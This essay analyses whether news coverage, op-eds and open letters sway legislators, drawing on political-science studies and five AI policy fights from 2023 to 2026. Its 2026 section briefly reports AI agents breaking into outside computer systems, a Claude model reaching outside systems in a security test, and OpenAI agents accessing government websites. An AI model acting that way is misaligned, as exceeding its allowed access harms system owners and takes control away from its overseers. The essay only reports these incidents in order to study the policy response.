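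Myers compares two neighbouring state senate districts in Wisconsin. In the 31st district, the *Eau Claire Leader-Telegram* had 63 per cent of newspaper sales, and 53 per cent of its readers lived in the district. That paper contributes 0.63 × 0.53, or about 0.33, to the score. People in the 10th district mostly bought two Minnesota papers. These papers had few of their readers in the district and little reason to cover its senator, and together they contribute only about 0.04. Using nearly a million articles from 272 newspapers, Myers confirmed that papers write more about a legislator when more of their readers live in the legislator's district.

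Snyder and Strömberg found that where this kind of accident left House members with less coverage, voters were less likely to remember their representative's name and less able to describe or rate him or her. The members also worked less for their constituencies and were, for example, less likely to testify at congressional hearings. According to the University of Chicago's (2010) summary of the study, overlap between districts and television markets had none of these effects, presumably because a television station with half an hour of news has little time for individual House members.

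Myers's estimates for state legislators are modest. With overlap one standard deviation higher, or 0.19 on the scale:

- legislators missed 8 per cent fewer votes, although they missed only 3.3 per cent of votes to begin with;
- they sponsored about two more bills, or 7 per cent more than the typical legislator;
- they were 3 per cent more likely to sit on a powerful committee, such as one that controls the budget.

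Their voting records also became more moderate. Democrats who narrowly win a seat vote very differently from Republicans who narrowly win a similar one, and greater newspaper overlap shrank that gap by about 5 per cent. Myers suggests that legislators who expect coverage may give more weight to what their voters want, or may learn more about it from the press.

This is good evidence that routine reporting changes what legislators do. The results held when Myers controlled for many other differences between high-overlap and low-overlap districts that could affect legislators, such as distance from the capital. He also compared legislators within the same chamber, session and party.

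The findings help AI safety advocates only indirectly. The coverage was about legislators and continued for years. The data don't address coverage of an advocacy group or a single signed article. The pressure from coverage also pushes members towards what their voters already want, so it helps an audit bill only where audits are popular.

Two practical lessons seem reasonable, though neither study tested them. First, advocates might do better with an op-ed about AI that names a member and runs in the member's local paper than with an essay in a national magazine, because the op-ed is much more like the coverage that worked. Second, a group might do well to offer its model bill first to members whose local papers follow them closely, because a legislator looking for another bill or two to sponsor can use a well-drafted proposal.

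### Fox News and how members vote

National news is harder to study because it reaches all 435 House offices on the same day, which leaves no group without it for comparison. *A New Sheriff in Town?*, the opening chapter of a book about Fox News, explains why that channel was an exception. When Fox News started in October 1996, it had to negotiate with thousands of small cable companies one at a time, so some districts received the channel years before others, for reasons that had little to do with their politics.

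In *The National News Media's Effect on Congress*, Clinton and Enamorado compared House members in districts that received Fox News with similar members in similar districts that did not. They measured how often each member voted with President Clinton on issues where he had taken a position. Because Fox News was conservative and highly critical of him, any influence it had should have made members vote with him less often.

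They compared changes over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between districts. Suppose average support fell from 50 to 42 per cent in the districts that gained the channel, and from 48 to 44 per cent in the others. Support fell by 8 points in the first group, but it also fell by 4 points where nobody could watch Fox News, so the channel's estimated effect is the remaining 4 points.

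Between 1996 and 1998, support fell only 0.4 points more in districts with Fox News than in those without, with a margin of error running from a 4.2-point fall to a 3.4-point rise. Between 1998 and 2000, on votes that weren't unanimous, it fell about 4 points more in districts with the channel. The difference was similar whether the channel had arrived before or after the 1998 election.

Other researchers have found that Fox News had shifted some voters towards the Republicans by 2000, and the delayed change in members came at about the same time. Clinton and Enamorado think members were protecting themselves against a change in their voters, but can't tell whether that change was real or imagined. Either way, the channel seems to have affected what members considered politically safe. It had no visible effect on who was re-elected, and newly elected members from Fox News districts were no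 more conservative than other newcomers.

The researchers also checked whether Fox News had simply entered districts whose members were already turning against the president. They found no sign of this, but the test's margins of error were too wide to rule out a modest shift.

A change of 4 points is about one contested vote in 25, and it took a television channel several years to produce. One op-ed would surely affect the average member's votes much less. Congressional staff credit the media with more influence. Clinton and Enamorado cite a survey in which 95 per cent of staffers said that media bias shapes decision-making in Congress.

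*A New Sheriff in Town?* opens with an anecdote about John Boehner, then Speaker of the House. When he told Representative Michele Bachmann that she could not have a seat on the powerful tax-writing committee, she threatened to complain on Fox News. Boehner later wrote that he had learned who really held the power. The paper treats Fox's power over lawmakers as a hypothesis, and its own evidence covers the channel's first 15 years.

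Research on Fox News found limited effects on elections and lawmaking. Strong Republican candidates became more willing to run in Republican-leaning districts held by Democrats. Those Democrats then became slightly more likely to side with Republicans on party-line votes, perhaps because they feared the stronger challengers. But Fox News gave Republicans no general advantage in elections, and the research found no evidence that it pushed policy substantially to the right.

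So the channel mainly affected members who already had reason to fear their own voters. An AI campaign would probably also work best on members whose seats are at risk and whose voters care about the issue, while members in safe seats could ignore it.

These results don't rule out a larger influence on which subjects Congress discusses. Clinton and Enamorado point out that if Fox News changed the agenda for everyone, members with and without the channel would have changed together, and the comparison would have missed it. Similarly, if a much-discussed op-ed in the *New York Times* led every office to take AI more seriously, no study of this kind could detect the change.

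### Why coverage can make a bill harder to pass

The studies so far suggest that press coverage brings a little more attention, effort and responsiveness to voters. But political scientists John Lovett and Mary Layton Atkinson argue that it usually makes bills less likely to pass.

Lovett (2021), in *The Politics of Herding Cats*, studied 40 years of *Washington Post* coverage alongside activity in Congress. Party leaders and committee chairs normally control what happens to a bill, and reporters go to them first for comment. Lovett says in an interview in the Niskanen Center's *How media coverage of Congress limits policymaking* that as coverage grows, reporters want fresh voices and other members see a chance to be heard. Each member offers a different version of the bill, which gives the leaders more demands to reconcile. If the leaders' majority is small, a few dissatisfied members can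 defeat them.

Lovett's recent example is the Republicans' 2017 attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act. The party agreed on repeal but not on how to do it. Moderates and hardliners in the House pressed for different bills under constant media coverage. The Senate would not accept the version the House settled on, and Senator John McCain's vote ended the effort.

He contrasts this with the immigration law of 1986. A Republican senator and a Democratic representative, who led the relevant subcommittees, worked on it together across three Congresses until they had compromises that party leaders would accept. By the 2000s, immigration attracted far more coverage, and at least one member used the issue to launch a presidential campaign. Bipartisan work continued but had lost most of its influence.

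Lovett accepts that publicity can help ordinary members. Representative Jack Kemp, for example, became a main figure behind one of the largest tax cuts of the modern era without ever sitting on the tax-writing committee. But Lovett thinks such success depends mostly on allies inside the institution, and that members can use the media to block proposals far more easily than to advance them. Leaders can also succeed under heavy coverage, as they did when they passed the Affordable Care Act, but he regards that as an extreme case.

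Reporters seek out conflict, which is a problem both for this argument and for the claim in other studies that coverage helps. Atkinson took a standard list of important laws and found that those passed by slim majorities received five times as much coverage as those with broad support. A bill already in trouble will therefore attract more reporters, so coverage would be associated with failure even if the coverage did no harm.

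Lovett's detailed cases make his explanation more believable because readers can follow members joining the debate as it grows. But farm subsidies, immigration and health care differ in many ways besides coverage. A review of the book in *Congress and the Presidency* adds that Lovett exaggerates leaders' control even in quiet times, because they hold their positions only with the consent of other members. It also says he pays too little attention to individual leaders' skill.

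Atkinson avoids the problem in two experiments, though she studied voters rather than Congress. She told all participants what a bill to increase school funding would do, that Democrats had proposed it, and what concerned the Republicans. Some then read that the debate was a partisan brawl, and others that lawmakers were looking for a compromise. People who read about the brawl were more likely to think the lawmaking process was broken, and many turned against the bill even if they liked what was in it.

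She found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In polls taken during the long fight over banning gay marriage, views on whether gay marriage should be legal stayed steady, but support for a ban fell. In *Combative Politics*, Atkinson (2017) uses this kind of reaction to explain why Americans often like a law's main provisions but oppose the law itself.

Other work supports her. In a survey experiment, Curry (2015) found that people generally approved less of a policy after reading about the partisan conflict or the special procedures used to pass it, whichever party they supported. In *On the Congress Beat*, Curry, Lee and Oldham found that stories of conflict dominated coverage of Congress's response to COVID-19, even though that response was almost entirely bipartisan. They attribute much of this to beat reporting, the practice of assigning journalists to cover Congress as a regular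 job.

News coverage is unlikely to explain advocates' proposals. Atkinson found that only about 3 per cent of *New York Times* articles about lawmaking over 30 years focused mainly on what the legislation would do. A reporter covering an audit bill would probably say more about who is blocking it than about how the audits work.

An op-ed has an advantage here because its author can write 800 words about the audits. It can also make matters worse if the author attacks opponents and gives reporters another fight to cover. None of these experiments tested op-eds, but they suggest that an advocate should avoid insults and describe a bill's supporters as people working out their differences.

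Atkinson's one exception to her pessimism is publicising a problem before anyone proposes a particular bill to address it, which she thinks can build agreement that the government should act. Reporters often cover social problems in a factual way that doesn't divide people by party. But advocates can't choose which solution politicians then adopt. After a well-publicised AI disaster, Congress might require audits, fund more research, or adopt a weak national standard that overrides stronger state laws.

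### Small AI provisions

The bills in these studies were mostly large and famous. AI safety groups often want something much smaller, such as a few paragraphs in the annual defence bill. Nobody appears to have tested whether coverage affects such provisions in the same way, so advocates have to draw inferences from the most similar cases that have been studied.

Lovett's closest example is farm subsidies, which get very little coverage. In such areas, committee leaders and a few interested members settle most questions among themselves. A provision about AI audits in a long defence bill probably works much the same way. If the committee chair supports the provision, publicity does little to help and may attract members who want to change or remove it. The Center for AI Policy obtained its three accepted edits this way, through private meetings.

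Atkinson's finding matters less for a provision this small, because voters can't be put off by an unpleasant debate over something they have never heard of. The danger comes from congressional leaders, who need to pass the defence bill and won't let it fail over a few paragraphs on AI. They can end an argument about those paragraphs by deleting them, so a controversy that would only slow down a separate bill could kill a small provision.

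The group has less to lose from publicity when the chair opposes the proposal or has no interest in it. If the group stays silent, nothing will happen. Publicity gives other members a reason to take up the issue, though the proposal may still fail.

Groups also can't count on keeping a provision quiet, because a trade association that dislikes it can call a reporter at any time. Atkinson points out that secrecy can itself attract coverage, as it did when the Clinton administration prepared its health care plan in secret and reporters began asking what it was hiding. She also objects to the strategy on principle, because voters should be able to see what their representatives are doing. A sensible group would keep a short explanation of its provision ready to publish, even if it would rather not use it.

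By this logic, publicity helps advocates most when they want to stop something. Many AI safety groups oppose federal preemption of state AI laws, which its supporters could try to attach to a large bill with little debate. If Lovett is right, news coverage would draw in governors' allies, committee members worried about their jurisdiction and anyone else with an objection, making it harder for leaders to hold the deal together. The same op-ed campaign might therefore help a good deal to defeat preemption but do very little to pass the audits its authors want instead.

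## Open letters and op-eds in five AI policy fights

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Less than four weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued against the ban in the *New York Times*. Reconstructing who acted, when and for what stated reasons gives a better chance of finding out whether his article helped than studies of newspapers in general, which can't settle the question.

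### How one case can support a causal claim

In process tracing, political scientists start with competing explanations for a decision and look for evidence that would be likely under one and unlikely under the others. Much of what advocates offer as proof of influence would be likely whether or not they had influenced the decision.

Suppose a senator quotes an op-ed about AI audits in a speech. To use invented numbers, the chance that she would quote it might be 50 per cent if it had changed her mind, and 40 per cent if she already supported audits and wanted a good quotation. Those chances are so close that the quotation is almost worthless as evidence of influence. Now suppose an unusual clause from the op-ed appears in her bill. The chance of that might be 10 per cent if she took the idea from the op-ed and 1 per cent if she didn't. Copied wording is rare, but on these numbers, finding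 it makes the odds of influence ten times higher.

The same four questions apply to each of the cases below:

1. Did publication come first? If not, it can't have caused the decision. If it did, many other things came first too.
2. Did legislators cite it? A citation proves that the text reached them, though politicians often quote material that supports what they already planned.
3. Who else was pressing for the same result? The more people there were, and the more power they had, the less the text needs to explain.
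4. What would probably have happened without it? Nobody can observe this, so the answer is always a judgement based on the other three.

All five fights are famous, so they are a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary op-ed. Most op-eds are not followed by a hearing, vote or veto that anyone could trace back to them.

### The pause letter and the Senate hearings of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 16 May a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor who had signed the letter. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk could not have prompted the hearing, because it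 was released two weeks later.

The pause letter came before the Senate hearing, but Fortune (2023) described it as a response to the release of GPT-4, so the release could have led to both. The senators' explanations support this reading. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, says they couldn't have held the hearing a year earlier because the technology had not yet reached the public's awareness. Its Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, spoke of several months of public fascination with tools such as ChatGPT, and of Congress's failure to regulate social media in time. Neither mentioned the letter in his opening remarks.

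Near the end of a hearing that lasted almost three hours, Hawley said that about 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on any further AI development. Marcus corrected him, saying that about 27,000 people had signed by then and that they wanted to stop only work on systems like a future GPT-5. The letter had reached an influential senator, but he had misunderstood its main demand.

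Hawley then asked each witness whether to pause. Altman said that safety tests and audits mattered more than a fixed number of months, and Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Marcus himself said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally" and would rather delay the mass release of new systems until someone outside the company had reviewed them. Hawley suggested that a pause might give people time to write safety standards, but Blumenthal warned that America's adversaries would not wait. Senator Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing." CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT* reported a consensus at the hearing that AI development would continue rapidly.

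Marcus agreed with Booker that a pause was unrealistic, and said he had signed to draw attention to how serious the problems were. By that standard the letter had some success, since it led every witness to state a position before the Senate, but it failed to make a pause look workable.

The committee also paid little attention to the warning about extinction. Blumenthal quoted Altman's own earlier description of superhuman machine intelligence as probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind, and said that his own biggest nightmare was job losses. Hawley listed the harms he had heard about: lost jobs, invasions of privacy, manipulation of people's behaviour and opinions, and damage to elections. Towards the end, Marcus remarked that they had hardly talked about long-term risk.

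Other publications shaped the questions more than the letter did. Hawley based his first round of questions on a roughly month-old research paper that found language models could predict public opinion from people's media habits. When Senator Dick Durbin asked which federal agency could respond to the dangers the witnesses had described, Marcus mentioned his own essay in the *Economist*, which suggested an international agency for AI. The essay was modestly useful because it gave a witness something to offer senators who were already interested. A Future of Life Institute memorandum also took up three pages of the official record, while a report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy took up more than 1,200. Senators submitted both documents for the record, but that doesn't prove anyone read them.

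The most striking pressure came from companies. Durbin said he couldn't recall large firms ever coming to the Senate before to plead for regulation. Altman proposed that the government license the most capable models, and according to the transcript, he had already met Blumenthal and Booker privately. Four senators at the hearing supported the idea of a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The pause letter's signatories had also asked for a dedicated regulator, in a less noticed passage, but the letter wasn't necessarily the source of the idea, since Senator Peter Welch had introduced a bill for a digital commission the year before.

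Senate interest in AI lasted through the summer. In July, Amodei and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were witnesses at a further hearing (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). All three had by then signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Signing may have helped the committee choose them, but a leading company's chief executive and two of the field's best-known scientists were obvious choices anyway. The Senate held two more hearings on AI on 12 September (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*), the day before the majority leader's first private forum on the subject.

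No law followed. Hawley and Blumenthal published a one-page framework in September 2023, and Green-Lowe complained in 2025 that they had not turned it into a bill. Four other senators produced a two-page framework in April 2024 and a bill that December, which covered only the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction. The Center for AI Policy did not publish a complete draft until April 2024, about a year after the pause letter. Anyone who wanted to act on the alarm of spring 2023 would have had to write a bill from scratch.

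Advocates had no bill ready, but a finished proposal might have got further than a one-page framework and still failed. Green-Lowe blames the failure of the bills his group edited on a historically unproductive Congress that passed almost nothing. Hawley and Blumenthal did not introduce a bill to make developers submit advanced systems for government evaluation until September 2025.

The hearing of 16 May would very probably have taken place without the pause letter, with the same companies making the same offers. The senators might have spent a few minutes less discussing whether to slow AI development.

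### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

California's fight over SB 1047 is a better test, because legislators had a complete bill to consider and both sides published a lot about it. Scott Wiener, then a state senator, introduced it in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules. The Center for AI Safety's Action Fund and Encode were among the bill's official sponsors, so safety groups had influence over the text before any of the summer's articles appeared.

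Most of the well-known publications came after the state Senate passed the bill by a large majority in May. On 6 August Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would harm open-source developers and universities. The next day Bengio, Russell, the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the law professor Lawrence Lessig published a letter to state leaders supporting it. In mid-August eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, opposed it in a public statement citing Li's expertise.

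Advocates hope a powerful politician will use their op-ed to justify a position, and Pelosi did this with Li's, or at least with Li's standing, within two weeks. Having a famous scientist on her side made her opposition easier to defend, but it is much less certain that the op-ed changed her mind. She represented San Francisco, where many AI companies have their offices, and she had colleagues and donors who disliked the bill.

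The publication that most clearly affected the bill's text was a letter from Anthropic. In July the company listed the amendments it wanted before it could support the bill. In August the legislature removed a planned state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener, the bill's author, acknowledged that some of the changes had come from Anthropic. The timing, the matching content and Wiener's confirmation are about as much evidence as process tracing can offer. But the letter worked because a leading AI developer was offering specific edits and possible support in return, neither of which an advocacy group's op-ed can offer.

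Anthropic then told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it at the end of August. In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill, and Hollywood actors and directors organised another. He vetoed it on 29 September.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. Both objections concerned whether the remedy was workable, and a long list of signatures did little to answer them. Newsom may also have had reasons he did not state. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed or criticised the bill, and a governor of California has strong reasons to keep such companies in the state.

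Newsom also announced that Li and other experts would help the state design better rules. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, reporting of safety incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote SB 53, a smaller bill, to reflect those recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but omits the vetoed bill's requirements for audits and a shutdown capability.

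The campaign for SB 1047 may have made SB 53 possible by showing that the legislature would pass an AI safety bill and that the governor needed an answer. But California might well have passed some AI law anyway. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, compared 385 state AI bills with each state's age, income and politics. California belonged to both groups of states with the most activity, one younger and leaning Democratic, the other richer with a Democratic governor. The study counts introduced AI bills of all kinds, so it can't explain why California chose SB 53 in particular, but it weakens the claim that a few letters were the main cause.

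Two years after the veto, California took up AI audits again. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Newsom signed laws that month setting up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. An advocate could argue that the advocacy in 2024 had made legislators more receptive. But by September 2026, AI agents had broken into outside computer systems and Newsom was in his last month of signing bills, either of which might also help explain the new laws.

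### The employees' "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, while SB 1047 was still in the legislature, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of them anonymous, published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for employees who go public after other channels have failed.

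The letter was addressed to companies, but it also described a gap in the law that mattered to legislators. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal because no law covered them yet. An employee who believed a model was dangerous could therefore lose her job for saying so, with no legal protection.

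In May 2025, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees who report violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The second protection would close the gap the letter described. California's SB 53 similarly protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

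A match this specific is stronger evidence of influence than a quotation, but weaker than copied wording, because whistleblower lawyers already knew about the gap from other industries and some existing laws protect people who report public dangers. Grassley had also promoted whistleblower laws for decades, so he probably didn't need the thirteen engineers to interest him in another one.

The letter was also one of several disclosures within a few months. In May 2024 the news site Vox had reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing equity if they refused to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Altman apologised and OpenAI dropped the practice. In July news broke of a whistleblower complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, about OpenAI's agreements. Grassley wrote to the company about the agreements soon afterwards. In September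 William Saunders, who had signed the letter, testified before Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee.

These events probably reinforced each other, so it makes little sense to credit the letter separately. It did add names and a list of demands to what might otherwise have remained one company's scandal. A staffer could also easily value the signatories' direct knowledge of how the companies worked and the fact that some had risked money by speaking.

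The idea spread beyond California. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed an AI transparency bill that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill failed for reasons related to the fight over state laws.

Without the letter, Grassley would probably still have taken an interest after the news about OpenAI's exit agreements, but it seems more likely that the bill would have been narrower, limited to illegal acts and gag clauses.

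### The attempts to bar state AI laws

On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives passed the budget bill, which included the ten-year ban on most state AI regulation. In his article of 5 June, Amodei called a ten-year ban too blunt given how fast AI was changing, and proposed that Congress require AI companies to disclose how they test for and limit serious risks.

Others had already objected to the ban when his article appeared. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress before the House vote, and 260 state legislators from all fifty states wrote two days before his article. Some Republicans in Congress were also objecting by early June, including Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who said she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the ban. In late June, seventeen Republican governors asked congressional leaders to drop the ban.

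The timing of the Senate's reversal suggests that a few people decided it. Under the rules for budget bills, Republican leaders needed only a simple majority, but they could lose no more than three of their own members. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws. She withdrew her support a day later, saying the deal could still let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. Without her vote, the ban no longer had a safe majority, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

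The 99 to 1 margin is weak evidence of how many senators anyone had persuaded, because most of them were voting on a proposal that had already collapsed. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

Blackburn's reasons were much closer to those of state officials than to Amodei's. Tennessee had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she had spent years working on children's safety online. Amodei wrote mainly about the dangers of advanced systems and his proposed disclosure rule, which the Senate did not adopt. Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, circulated a Punchbowl News report from that November mentioning states' rights Republicans in connection with the collapse.

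His op-ed may still have mattered in a smaller way, because once the head of a major AI company opposed the ban, senators could no longer assume that the whole industry wanted it. But governors could tell Republican senators that leaders of their own party, in their own states, objected. Of the two June 2025 publications, the governors' letter probably contributed much more to the ban's defeat.

Supporters of preemption soon tried again. In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said Republicans were considering adding it to the annual defence bill. That also failed, and on 11 December President Trump signed an executive order instead. According to the consultancy FGS Global (2025), the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and both California's Democratic attorney general and Florida's Republican governor objected.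 Opponents of state AI regulation were also using more than letters in this period. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported a surge of political spending against such regulation.

One of the most effective letters in the fight came from the White House. In February 2026, Broadband Breakfast reports, its office for relations with the states told the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was categorically opposed to Fiefia's bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The letter didn't need scientists' signatures, and had none, because the White House could make life difficult for Republican legislators. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in a June primary, by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, and he told a panel in December that he would bring the bill back, according to Keith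 (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

Congress's newer proposals would preempt state laws in exchange for federal safety rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in early June. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote to oppose a three-year freeze in a House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. They predicted that technology companies would use it in court to get state laws struck down.

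The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, still had a preemption clause. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would have barred states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's revised summary in November changed the clause into the kind of floor that Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies had asked Senate leaders for in September.

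The election was probably the main cause of this change, although the timing and content also suggest that the letter writers succeeded. Democrats had won both chambers two weeks before Trahan published her summary. She had accepted the original clause to get a Republican partner, and with a Democratic majority coming she no longer had to. The state lawmakers' letter was already public when she and Obernolte introduced the bill in July with the clause still in it, and the clause changed only after the election.

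### Warnings, AI incidents and the White House accord in 2026

The events of September 2026 came close together, so their order matters. The sequence below is from Lau and colleagues, except for the report on the Senate draft, which is from Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

| Date in September 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early in the month | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and publicly warns of a race to self-improving superintelligence |
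| The next day | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident in which a Claude model reached outside systems during a security test |
| 12th | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman endorses it |
| 14th | News emerges of a Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws |
| 19th | Trump announces an "AI Force" and promises not to hinder the industry |
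| 25th | Politico reports that OpenAI's agents accessed US government websites, and OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 28th | OpenAI announces that it won't release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29th | Trump and six technology companies sign a voluntary accord |

Coxon's resignation post spread widely and went further than the "Right to Warn" letter. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both of acting irresponsibly. Amodei then called on the industry to improve its models more slowly and promised outside evaluators access inside Anthropic.

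Altman said within hours that he agreed and that OpenAI would match Amodei's commitment on evaluators. Few essays have had such a direct effect, though the promise required little of OpenAI at that point. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay without promising anything similar.

Within a week, the essay also led four paying users of AI chatbots to sue Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, arguing that rivals who agree to slow down together break competition law. The companies' lawyers will presumably now review any joint statement on the pace of AI development before their chief executives sign it.

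Trump publicly dismissed AI safety warnings that month as a "hoax", and on 19 September he blamed Democrats for rising concern about AI. Ten days later he signed the accord, which commits the companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The auditors resemble the outside evaluators Amodei had asked for, but the accord relies on self-policing, and AI safety advocates had been calling for audits for years. Signing it also let Trump appear to respond without accepting any new law.

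Without Amodei's essay, Altman would have had no evaluator pledge to match. OpenAI would probably still have paused training, because the pause came on the day of the news about government websites, almost two weeks after the essay. The Senate draft would also have existed, since staff are very unlikely to have written something so complicated in the two days after the essay was published.

The incidents explain much more of the government's response than Amodei's writing does. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent AI security incidents and the companies' safeguards. On 16 October, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Both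 actions addressed what the agents had done, and neither depended on officials having read Amodei.

The two causes also worked together, because Coxon, Amodei and others offered an interpretation of the incidents. Concern in August was mostly about cybersecurity, but in September it shifted to the possibility that people might lose control of AI systems. A staffer who had read only about a break-in might have asked for better security rules, while one who had also read Coxon's post could see the same break-in as a warning about losing control.

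Congress did very little with either. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Late that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a relatively toothless one on electricity costs. Legislators had heard the warnings by then, so a lack of attention can't explain why they didn't act.

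In October, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico obtained it. Under the draft, a court could block a model only if it created a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, including California's SB 53. AI safety advocates criticized it as weaker than the FRONTIER Act and at odds with Anthropic's reputation. Nathan Calvin of Encode warned that it could make dangerous models harder to block than they are under current law.

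In response to public criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would change the proposal's preemption language and reconsider its risk thresholds. No legislator had introduced the proposal yet. The critics had leverage that most op-ed writers lack, because Anthropic depends on its reputation as the safety-minded company and its essay a month earlier had raised expectations.

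Since the election on 3 November, House members from both parties have launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members, Lau and colleagues report in their November roundup. The caucus plans to help write bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Trahan's reworked FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop their successors with little human involvement.

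The summer's events readily explain the incident reports in Trahan's bill. Its rules on self-improvement are harder to trace to the break-ins at outside computer systems alone, but self-improvement was the subject of Coxon's warning. These rules are the best sign that the year's published warnings influenced a federal bill, though the evidence is circumstantial. Researchers and AI companies had been discussing self-improvement long before September, and Trahan's staff could have heard the idea in any number of briefings.

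The AI-related measures with the most momentum concern electricity bills and chip sales. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that includes protections for people whose electricity bills rise because of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring. Voters had just passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which gave senators solid evidence of public concern. A scandal at the chip maker Nvidia, which broke at the end of October, had revived questions about its sales to China. The Republican speaker and the Democratic leader in the House both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and members could draw on several bills they had already introduced. By the start of December neither measure had become law, but both had advanced further than any binding rule on how companies train or release advanced models.

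### The five cases against the four questions

| Case | Did publication come first? | Did legislators cite it? | Who else was pressing? | What would probably have happened without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter and extinction statement, 2023 | The letter came before the May hearing, the statement after it | Hawley raised the letter but misdescribed it, and other senators rejected a pause | OpenAI and IBM, with public excitement about ChatGPT | The same hearing, with less discussion of slowing down |
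| SB 1047 and SB 53, 2024–25 | Most op-eds and letters came after the bill, but before the veto | Pelosi invoked Li, and Wiener credited Anthropic for amendments | Large AI companies, members of Congress, safety groups that sponsored the bill | Without Anthropic's letter, a stricter bill, and quite possibly the same veto |
| "Right to Warn" letter, 2024 | Before the federal whistleblower bill, but after reports on OpenAI's exit agreements | A signatory testified, and the later bill addressed a gap the letter described | Journalists, other whistleblowers, and Grassley himself | Probably a whistleblower bill, perhaps a narrower one |
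| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Amodei's op-ed came before the Senate vote, but after two large letters from state officials | Blackburn's stated reasons were closer to the state officials' concerns than to Amodei's | Governors, attorneys general, states' rights Republicans | Without the op-ed, probably the same result; without the governors, much less certain |
| Warnings and accord, 2026 | Before the accord, but after the first AI incidents | Trump dismissed such warnings, and Trahan's revised bill covers self-improvement | Regulators reacting to incidents, and voters angry about data centres | No matching pledge from Altman, but most of the same government action |

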